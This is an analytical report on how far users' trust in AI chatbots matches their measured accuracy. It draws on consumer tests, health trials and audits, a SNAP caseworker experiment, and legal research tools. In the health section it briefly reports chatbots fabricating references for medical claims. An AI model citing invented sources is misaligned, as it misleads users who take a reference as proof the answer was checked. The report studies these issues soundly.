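The company can be fairly confident that users overtrust the tax answers and summaries, but it can't yet say whether they overtrust or undertrust the other two.

These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. If 100 questions about summaries concern only ten documents, one confusing document can produce many errors at once. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. A company with the same problem would need about nine times as many answers to get the precision it would have if they were independent. Several ratings from one person are not independent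 either, because someone who trusts chatbots will tend to rate all the answers highly.

### What the Which? figures can support

In September 2025, the UK consumer organisation Which? measured both trust in AI search tools and the quality of their answers. Its *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* surveyed 4,189 UK adults. In its *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, experts reviewed 228 responses from six tools to 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Five tools answered every question, but Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries above the search results, appeared for only 28.

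| Tool | Users who trusted it "a fair amount" or "a lot" | Quality score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70–72% | 64 |
| Gemini | 70–72% | 69 |
| Copilot | 70–72% | 68 |
| Meta AI | 60% | 55 |

The trust figure is a percentage of people, and it doesn't measure how many answers those people believe to be correct. Subtracting the accuracy score from it therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT's users overtrust it by 6 to 8 points. Suppose 71% of users trust a tool. If they think it is right 80% of the time and the other users think it is right 50% of the time, average perceived accuracy is 71%. If those estimates are 95% and 80% instead, the average is 91%.

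The result of the subtraction also depends on the survey question. Which? also asked users about AI search tools in general, and 47% said they trusted the results to a "reasonable" or "great" extent. Subtracting ChatGPT's score from that figure gives −17, which would suggest serious undertrust. Different answer options, which are unrelated to ChatGPT's accuracy, may explain much of the difference between 47% and 71%.

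The Which? quality score combined ratings for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so it isn't a share of correct answers either. Ethical responsibility included whether an answer carried suitable warnings, so an answer with every fact right could lose marks for not telling the user to consult a professional. This is sensible for a consumer guide, but it means the score can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

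The figures do support the more modest conclusion that users trusted the three main tools, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, almost equally. They trusted Meta AI less, and it also had the lowest score. With at least 742 users per tool, the difference in trust is too large to be sampling error, though some users may have been judging the company and not the answers. The similar trust in the three main tools isn't necessarily a mistake, because their scores differed by at most 5 points and each was an average over only 40 questions. If a tool's marks varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), its score would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

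Which? described "a worrying mismatch" between trust and the standard of the responses. The experts found errors that could cost people money, but Which? didn't ask users how many answers they thought were right, so it couldn't show that they expected fewer errors than they got. Academic research has the same problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much of it still measures trust with a single overall rating.

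A repeat of the study could produce a real map with fairly small changes. Experts would mark each answer right or wrong before scoring anything else, and a sample of each tool's users would estimate the chance that the same answers were correct. Frequent and infrequent users probably belong in separate cells, since 64% of frequent users in the survey trusted AI search tools to a reasonable or great extent, against 31% of the others.

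### Averages that hide bad cells

Gemini scored 69 overall in the Which? test, and Google's AI Overviews scored 70. But Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*, Which?'s article on the test, that AI Overviews did better on law and on health and diet, while Gemini did better on money and on consumer rights and travel.

Two tools can also rank differently on a single question than they do overall. Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, but Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score, corrected it.

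Averages can hide problems inside a cell as well. Suppose 80% of the questions about medicines concern common combinations, which the product answers correctly 97% of the time, and the rest concern rarer ones, which it answers correctly 62% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.90, as in the example. If users rate both kinds at 93%, the gap is −0.04 for the common combinations and +0.31 for the rarer ones. The cell's overall gap would be +0.03, too small to prompt a closer look.

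### The largest gap among many cells

Splitting cells further creates the opposite risk, because the more gaps a company measures, the more likely one is to look large by chance. Suppose it maps 40 cells with 100 graded answers each, and that true accuracy is 80% in every cell and users' trust matches it exactly. The largest measured gap will still average about +9 points, and there is a 64% chance that at least one cell will show statistically significant overtrust.

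The simplest protection is to grade a fresh sample for the few cells with the largest gaps and report only the new figures. A real gap should reappear, while one produced by chance will usually shrink. A statistical model of all the cells together can also help by pulling extreme results from small cells towards the average. NIST reports that such models usually give narrower margins of error for accuracy on benchmarks, but they rely on more assumptions about the data.

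### Overtrust on hard questions and undertrust on easy ones

In the four-cell example, the lower the accuracy, the larger the gap. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. It can occur even when people aren't especially gullible about hard subjects. Users in the example gave tax answers the lowest ratings, but those ratings were still far too high for the answers' accuracy.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favour an explanation of this kind in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, in which difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence. They found the same pattern in 11 language models' confidence in their own answers. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on a set of logic questions, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

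Part of the pattern can be an artefact of how researchers calculate it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that psychologists had paid too little attention to such artefacts. If a cell's sample includes too many wrong answers by chance, its measured accuracy is too low and its gap is too high by the same amount. The cells that look hardest will therefore tend to show the most overtrust, even if the true gap is the same everywhere. The limits of the scale also affect the gap, because when every answer in a cell is right, users can't overrate it and any rating below 100% counts as undertrust.

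A company can avoid the shared error by using half of a cell's graded answers to decide how hard the cell is and the other half to calculate the gap. Michael and colleagues avoided it in one test by calculating the true probabilities from US life tables. They told models a person's sex and minimum age, asked them to guess the age of death, and then asked how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the truth. For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Chance errors in grading can't explain that difference, so the effect is real at least for these models.

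### When to redraw the map

A map describes one version of a product, and an update can make its accuracy half outdated at once. In its reply to Which?, OpenAI called GPT-5 its latest default model and its most accurate so far. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how accurate ChatGPT is now. If an update raised accuracy on tax allowances from 0.70 to 0.90 and users' ratings stayed at 0.88, the gap would fall from +0.18 to −0.02, and a warning based on the old map would discourage people from using good answers.

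A company should redraw the affected cells when any of the following happens:

- It changes the model, its instructions or the sources it can search.
- It changes how answers look, for instance by adding links or shortening them, since presentation affects perceived accuracy.
- The facts change, as tax allowances can at the start of a tax year.
- People begin asking different questions, or a new group of users arrives. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* found that the mix of topics changed substantially over time.
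- A widely reported failure, or a long run without one, may have changed how much users trust the product.

After releasing a new model, the company can grade its answers to the same questions it used for the old one. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because some questions are hard for both and this shared difficulty then cancels out. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this comparison is as precise as giving each model a separate set of twice as many questions. The company should still replace some of the questions each time, because people ask new things and developers may have tuned the model on the old questions.

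Perceived accuracy takes longer to update because people have to rate the new model's answers. Until then, the company can plot the new model's accuracy against the old ratings, as long as it marks those cells as provisional.

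## How far do people overtrust AI on health questions?

Many people ask chatbots about health, and a wrong answer can delay treatment. In June 2026, 34% of American adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew Research Center). A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

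Questions about a diagnosis and questions about symptoms belong in separate cells, because someone who asks about a diagnosis already has the right medical term to type in, while someone who asks about symptoms has to decide which ones to mention. Researchers have usually measured either how good the answers are or what people think of them, and seldom both for the same answers.

### What people say about chatbots' health answers

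Most people who get health information from chatbots don't call it highly accurate. In an October 2025 survey of 5,111 American adults, 18% of these users called the information highly accurate and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate, according to Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026). Among people who get health information from health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate, as did 48% of those who use major health websites.

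These figures suggest that the public doesn't believe everything a chatbot says about health. But, like the Which? trust figures, they don't show how many answers users expect to be right.

People who often get health information from chatbots trust it much more than other users do. Of these frequent users, 45% called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who get it sometimes or rarely. People may use chatbots more because they trust them, or trust them more after good experiences. Either way, frequent users presumably ask a large share of the questions, so the average question probably comes from someone more trusting than the average user.

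Users also rate the information as more helpful than accurate. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 47% found it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% not helpful. Both ratings can be right, since a chatbot that makes mistakes can still help someone prepare questions for a doctor. But some people act on the answers without seeing a doctor. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that one in seven patients avoided a clinical visit after using AI, although some of those visits may have been unnecessary.

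People also trust advice less when they are told that it comes from AI. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 American adults read advice attributed to a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). For advice on cholesterol and chest pain, average credibility on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.53 for the nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent than others did, but the correlation was only 0.18 and doesn't show that they preferred it to the human nurse.

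Half of the participants read accurate advice that went against common expectations, such as treating chest pain as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. They rated this advice 3.12 on average, compared with 3.46 for advice that fitted expectations. The difference was larger for chest pain (0.48) than for cholesterol (0.20). Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of the advice mattered more than its source. This is true of whether participants thought the patient should follow the advice, but content and source had about the same effect on credibility.

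The experiment included only accurate advice, so the lower ratings for surprising advice are a sign of undertrust. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether participants would have resisted wrong advice, and they might have rated an error highly if it agreed with common sense.

### Wrong answers rated as highly as a doctor's

Shekar and colleagues (2024) did include wrong answers in their study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which NEJM AI published in 2025. The 300 participants rated answers to medical questions, some written by doctors for an online forum and the others by an early language model. Physicians had graded the AI answers as having high or low accuracy.

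Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, including validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors' on average, though that difference may be due to chance. Participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors', even when the AI's advice could have been harmful.

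This is the most direct evidence that people overtrust wrong health answers, because the ratings and the grades are for the same texts. But the doctors' answers are easy to outscore, because a doctor replying to a stranger on a forum may write only a few lines, and the Irvine experiments suggest that people mistake length for accuracy. Comparing the high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers with each other would be fairer, since the same model wrote both. Only the high-accuracy answers scored significantly above the doctors', but this alone doesn't prove that participants noticed the difference in accuracy.

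As in Warren and colleagues' study, the ratings weren't probabilities and the researchers chose the mix of answers, so we can't tell from the results how large the gap between trust and accuracy was. A newer model would presumably give fewer low-accuracy answers, but those might be just as convincing.

The surveys and this experiment are compatible because a person can doubt chatbots in general and still believe a wrong answer that reads well. Pew asked people to judge chatbots as a source, while Shekar and colleagues asked them to judge particular texts.

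### The accuracy of a person using a chatbot

Getting a useful answer is harder than reading a finished one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested the whole process with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

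The researchers randomly assigned participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

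When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

Much of the information was lost at two points, the first being when participants described their scenarios to the model. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, well below their rates when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. Sixteen began with incomplete information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with a gallstones scenario never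 told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Small omissions could have serious results. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, so GPT-4o may have responded sensibly to what each person wrote, although Bean and colleagues present the difference as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started.

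The second loss was between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were hardly better than random picks from the suggestions.

The scoring may explain some of the fall. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and participants' answers were short. This doesn't apply to the level of care, where participants and models chose from the same five options and participants still did worse than GPT-4o or Command R+ alone.

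Overtrust can't explain most of this. In many conversations, the model named a relevant condition and the participant left it out. This is under-reliance, as with the clinicians who kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. Participants were also more confident in their choice of care when it was right, so they had some sense of their own accuracy. But people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though it had not improved their decisions. They may have overestimated how much it helped, or found it convenient.

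The trial means that a map's cell about symptoms should show the accuracy of the person and the system together. If people believe that using GPT-4o will lead them to a relevant condition 70% of the time (an invented figure), the gap depends on whether the company subtracts that joint accuracy or the accuracy of the system alone.

| Accuracy measured from | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | −25 points |
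| GPT-4o's suggestions in conversation | 65.7% | +4 points |
| The participant's final answer | below 34.5% | more than +35 points |

The first row would suggest that people should trust the model more, and the last that they badly overestimate what they will get out of it. The last row is the relevant one because the harm comes from what people decide, so the company should ask users how likely their own conclusion is to be right. For simple factual questions, such as the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, the system's accuracy alone is a reasonable substitute for the accuracy of users' conclusions, because users have little to leave out when they ask.

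Tests without human participants did not predict the results with real people. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. How well they did on each scenario was unrelated to how well people did. Exam questions did not predict people's results either. Models that scored above 80% on a topic sometimes had users who scored below 20%.

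The trial has limits too. Participants were acting out a scenario, so they had no pain of their own to describe and little reason to worry. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and a newer model that asked better questions could get more of the relevant details from users. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether improvements in models will lead to better results for the people using them.

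### What the 2026 audits tested

Two widely reported audits from April 2026 measured the quality of chatbots' medical answers without involving users. In the first, published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, ten on each of cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including the 19.6% they rated highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026).

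The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, so the 50% figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions. They acknowledge that this approach may have overstated the problem. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm, which is a broader standard than factual error.

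Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on closed questions, which often had one correct answer. They were best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They almost always answered confidently, and refused only two of 250 questions.

The models were already old when the audit appeared. PsyPost lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. OpenAI had released GPT-4o well before Tiller and colleagues ran their test, and Bean and colleagues used it in 2024.

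The second, more recent audit, in *JAMA Network Open*, tested diagnosis. Researchers gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard clinical cases between January and December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models received each case in stages, and medical students scored their answers at every stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

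The hospital group Mass General Brigham reports that every model in its study reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information about a patient. But TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

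This seems to conflict with the trial, in which models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. But the trial gave the models the whole scenario and accepted a single match, while the audit scored the list as a whole. People who ask what is causing their symptoms usually have only some of the relevant facts, so the early stages of the audit are closer to ordinary use than the final diagnosis. A map that used the 90% figure for such questions would make the chatbots look far more accurate than they are.

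The audit's main score isn't suitable for a map either because, like the Which? quality score, it isn't a share of correct answers. It is the area of a polygon that represents accuracy in five domains of clinical reasoning (HealthDay, 2026). If the domains are plotted on equally spaced axes, a model that scores 0.9 in four and 0.2 in one would get about 0.56, although its average accuracy is 0.76. This usefully penalises a model with one serious weakness.

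Smaller studies have tested newer models on easier material. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, graded 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four of 11 answers from Microsoft's Copilot and four of 11 from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. None from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did, and no answer was potentially harmful. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and by the Wilson interval, one with no errors in 11 could still be wrong about a quarter of the time. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

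Chatbots can also give unreliable references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A user who took a reference as proof that someone had checked the answer could be badly misled, even if the advice was sound.

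### Where models match or beat doctors

People who prefer a doctor's advice aren't always choosing the more accurate source. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which language models working alone solved diagnosis problems better than doctors did, whether or not the doctors had a model's help. On such problems, a patient who cared only about accuracy would be wrong to trust the doctor more than the model.

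More recent results are mixed and depend on how researchers measure performance. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). But on five objective measures of clinical competence, the experts scored an average of 37 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model. The experts were also rated better at interviewing, the skill that would have helped most in the UK trial.

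People could therefore trust the same chatbot too little when they paste in a complete set of results, and too much when they type "headache, what should I do?"

### Which gaps researchers have measured

None of these studies took a representative sample of health answers, asked people how likely the answers were to be right, and then graded those same answers. The evidence varies a good deal by type of question.

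| Kind of question | Quality measured | Belief measured | Evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical questions, wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Overtrust, for an early model |
| Accurate but surprising advice | Yes | Yes | Some undertrust |
| What care symptoms need | Yes, with users | Yes, as confidence in the decision | Not reported as a gap |
| Possible causes of symptoms | Yes | No | Assumed |
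| Nutrition, stem cells and athletic performance | Yes, on questions designed to mislead | No | Assumed |
| References for medical claims | Yes | No | Assumed |
| Support with loneliness or depression | No agreed standard | Only as general opinion | Undefined |

Overtrust has come closest to being fully measured in decisions about the level of care. Participants in the UK trial rated their confidence in each decision, and 43.0% of the decisions were right. The researchers have published the data, so anyone could compare confidence with accuracy, though a confidence rating isn't quite the same as a probability.

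The public is sceptical of using chatbots for loneliness and depression. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. For depression, the figures are 36% and 17%. These are opinions about other people's use, so they don't show whether people who turn to a chatbot for support trust it too much.

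The assumed gaps between trust and accuracy may well be real, especially for nutrition, where bad answers came with few caveats. Researchers could check fairly easily by showing ordinary users the answers the auditors have already graded and asking how likely each is to be right. They would also need to add questions that people actually ask, because users might overrate answers to questions designed to mislead a chatbot but judge answers to everyday questions accurately.

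## What do law, public services, news and software show?

Researchers in law, news and software, like those in health, have seldom measured accuracy and trust on the same answers. Public services are the exception, because an experiment with caseworkers in California measured both.

| Field | What researchers graded | What they asked people or observed | Same answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Chatbot suggestions about food assistance | Caseworkers' decisions and their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy | Yes |
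| Law | Answers from legal research tools | Willingness to act on legal advice | No |
| News | Answers about current events | Trust in AI summaries in general | No |
| Software | Security flaws in generated code | Developers' trust and checking | No |

### Caseworkers and food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps low-income American households buy food. Its rules are complicated, so many applicants get help from caseworkers at nonprofit organisations, who may have to know a dozen other programmes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's accuracy affects these caseworkers' accuracy.

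Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. (A senior on Social Security can, but a younger adult without a disability can't.) The researchers based the questions on mistakes that auditors often find in real cases, had two experts confirm each answer, and asked the caseworkers not to use Google or any other tool.

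A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had generated the suggestions in advance. For each question, the researchers picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong one. They could then vary the chatbot's accuracy between caseworkers, so that it was right on 24 of the 45 questions for one and on all 45 for another.

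| Chatbot shown | Caseworkers | Chatbot's average accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 98% | 76% |

(The chatbot averages follow from the number of caseworkers at each level of accuracy.)

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points to 76%, but caseworkers would have scored 98% if they had copied every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call the levelling off in caseworkers' accuracy the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

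Inattention may explain part of the shortfall. Midway through the test, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and someone who clicks through without reading will ignore good suggestions along with bad ones. But the results pointed in the same direction among those who passed, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Gains from right suggestions and losses from wrong ones

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a correct suggestion, some saw a wrong one and the control group saw none. The researchers didn't ask for an answer before showing the suggestion, so the control group's answers are used to estimate what the others would have answered without one.

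Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion from the chatbot, and about 20% with a wrong one. The error acceptance rate was therefore at most about 80%, and probably lower, because some wrong answers will have been options the chatbot hadn't suggested.

These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If it is right on a share $a$ of such questions, the average change in caseworkers' accuracy, in percentage points, is

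$$35a - 18(1 - a)$$

which is zero when $a$ = 18/53, or about 34%. Even a poor chatbot helps on questions that caseworkers usually get wrong, because there are few right answers for it to overturn.

The control group got at least 75% of the easy questions right, so a correct suggestion could add at most 25 points. A wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by about two thirds, or at least 50 points. A chatbot would therefore have to be right at least two thirds of the time to avoid lowering caseworkers' overall accuracy on easy questions. This threshold is very approximate because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Still, a chatbot that was right half the time would probably help caseworkers with hard questions and make them worse at easy ones.

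### Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy

At the end of the test, caseworkers estimated what percentage of the chatbots' suggestions had been correct. Experts had graded the same suggestions, so perceived accuracy can be compared directly with measured accuracy. The caseworkers' average estimate was 76%, but the chatbots' average accuracy was 86%, so caseworkers undertrusted them by about 10 points overall.

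However, the caseworkers' estimates were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the chatbot they had used, with a correlation of 0.04. This suggests that the average estimate was about the same in every group. If it was 76% in each, the gap was about +13 points for the least accurate chatbots, −11 for the middle group and −22 for the most accurate. In Lee and See's terms, the caseworkers' trust had hardly any resolution. The overall gap also depended on how many caseworkers used each chatbot. More than half of those who saw suggestions had a nearly perfect one. With equal numbers in the three groups, the overall gap would have been about −7 points instead of −10.

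Caseworkers' behaviour was just as unresponsive to the chatbots' quality. They reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Whether they followed a suggestion seems to have depended mostly on how inclined they were to follow chatbots in general.

Caseworkers who thought the chatbot more accurate scored higher on the test, but they didn't need good judgement to do so. Even the least accurate chatbot, at 53%, did slightly better than the average caseworker working alone, so accepting every suggestion improved most people's scores. It would have lowered them if the chatbots had been less accurate than the caseworkers.

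Gosciak and colleagues conclude that unused correct suggestions are a much larger problem than accepted errors. This is true for the average score if chatbots are as accurate as the best ones in the experiment. It is less clear whether it is true for the people the caseworkers serve, because the test counted every question equally. Wrongly telling a family that it doesn't qualify for food assistance may do far more harm than a correct suggestion about a minor deduction does good.

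The experiment also made the chatbot easier to use than a real one. The study was inspired by a chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. That chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers rewrote them as open questions like those a caseworker would type. But Nava's chatbot quotes the policy documents it draws on, which the suggestions in the experiment didn't do, and caseworkers at their desks can also search the web or phone a colleague. Caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

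Each caseworker gave one estimate for all the suggestions, so the study can't show whether they at least had more doubts about the wrong ones. Researchers repeating the study could ask for a probability after each suggestion, as in the Irvine experiments.

### Acting on legal advice

In law, the most direct evidence about trust comes from members of the public. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK participants advice on 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Both GPT-4o and a lawyer who specialised in the field had answered each question. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

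| Group | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the source (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Not told the source, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Told the source (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

In both experiments, people who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on a lawyer's. Among those who did know, the difference may be due to chance. The AI label therefore did not lower people's confidence below their confidence in a lawyer. By contrast, Landrum and colleagues found that people considered health advice less credible when it came from ChatGPT than from a nurse.

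These experiments measured willingness to act on the advice but not whether it was correct, so they can't show overtrust. Some of the advice suggests that readers could have missed important differences. One person asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and based its advice on it. The lawyer inferred that the ticket must refer to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that section prohibits.

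In another case, a council had rejected someone's plan for a coloured metal fence, and GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who took GPT-4o's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

### Error rates of legal research tools

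Lawyers can buy tools that search statutes and court decisions before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that an earlier evaluation of such tools found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries, although their makers had marketed some as hallucination-free.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the best-known legal AI products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on comparing the law of all 50 American states, a task their makers advertise them for. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%.

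The two tools made opposite kinds of mistakes. Westlaw AI found 91% of the rules that existed, but only about half of its yes answers were right. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its yes answers but found only 29% of the rules. A lawyer would mainly need to check the states Westlaw AI listed and the states Lexis+ AI left out. The tools' overall accuracy figures, which are six points apart, don't show this difference.

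Both scores may be too low. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled by hand, and the tables had omissions. Afane and colleagues corrected for these only when grading STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to develop, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. Some of Westlaw AI's apparent false alarms may also have been real rules. The researchers also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw AI's 300-character limit.

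On other legal questions, AI tools have matched or outperformed lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal products and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 research questions typical of private practice. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of one another. A lawyer who refused to use such a tool on these questions might be trusting it too little, while one who used Westlaw AI to compare 50 states might be relying on little better than a coin toss.

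Whether a study grades whole answers or individual claims can affect the measured error rate as much as the type of question does. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems assembled by researchers on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. One system based on GPT-5 had at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection, but only about 1.5% of its individual claims were unsupported, because its answers contained an average of 18 claims. A user who expected 98% of those claims to be right would be well calibrated, but would trust the system too much if they expected 98% of its answers to be free of errors.

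Benchmarks can also miss errors if every question includes a right answer. Demir used 5,314 questions that asked what legal rule an American court had cited a case for. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right option 88% of the time. Demir then removed the correct option from 1,670 of the questions and added "none of these". Six general-purpose models still picked a wrong option on 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini did best, at 38%. These were mostly small, cheap models with little or no reasoning switched on, so stronger ones might do better. But a lawyer looking for a precedent often doesn't know whether one exists, so a score on questions that all have an answer may give lawyers too much confidence in a model.

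### Court filings with invented citations

The most widely quoted figure about AI errors in law is the number of cases in a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris. The database collects court decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods, and it had 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the cases involve people who represented themselves rather than lawyers.

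Demir counted 933 cases, out of the 2,203 then in the database, in which someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. These errors are harder to catch than invented citations because looking up the authority confirms that it exists.

The count can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many filings are made with AI. Charlotin logged 1,390 cases in 2026 up to 23 November. With invented totals for illustration, that would be 1.4% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, or 0.014% of 10 million. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

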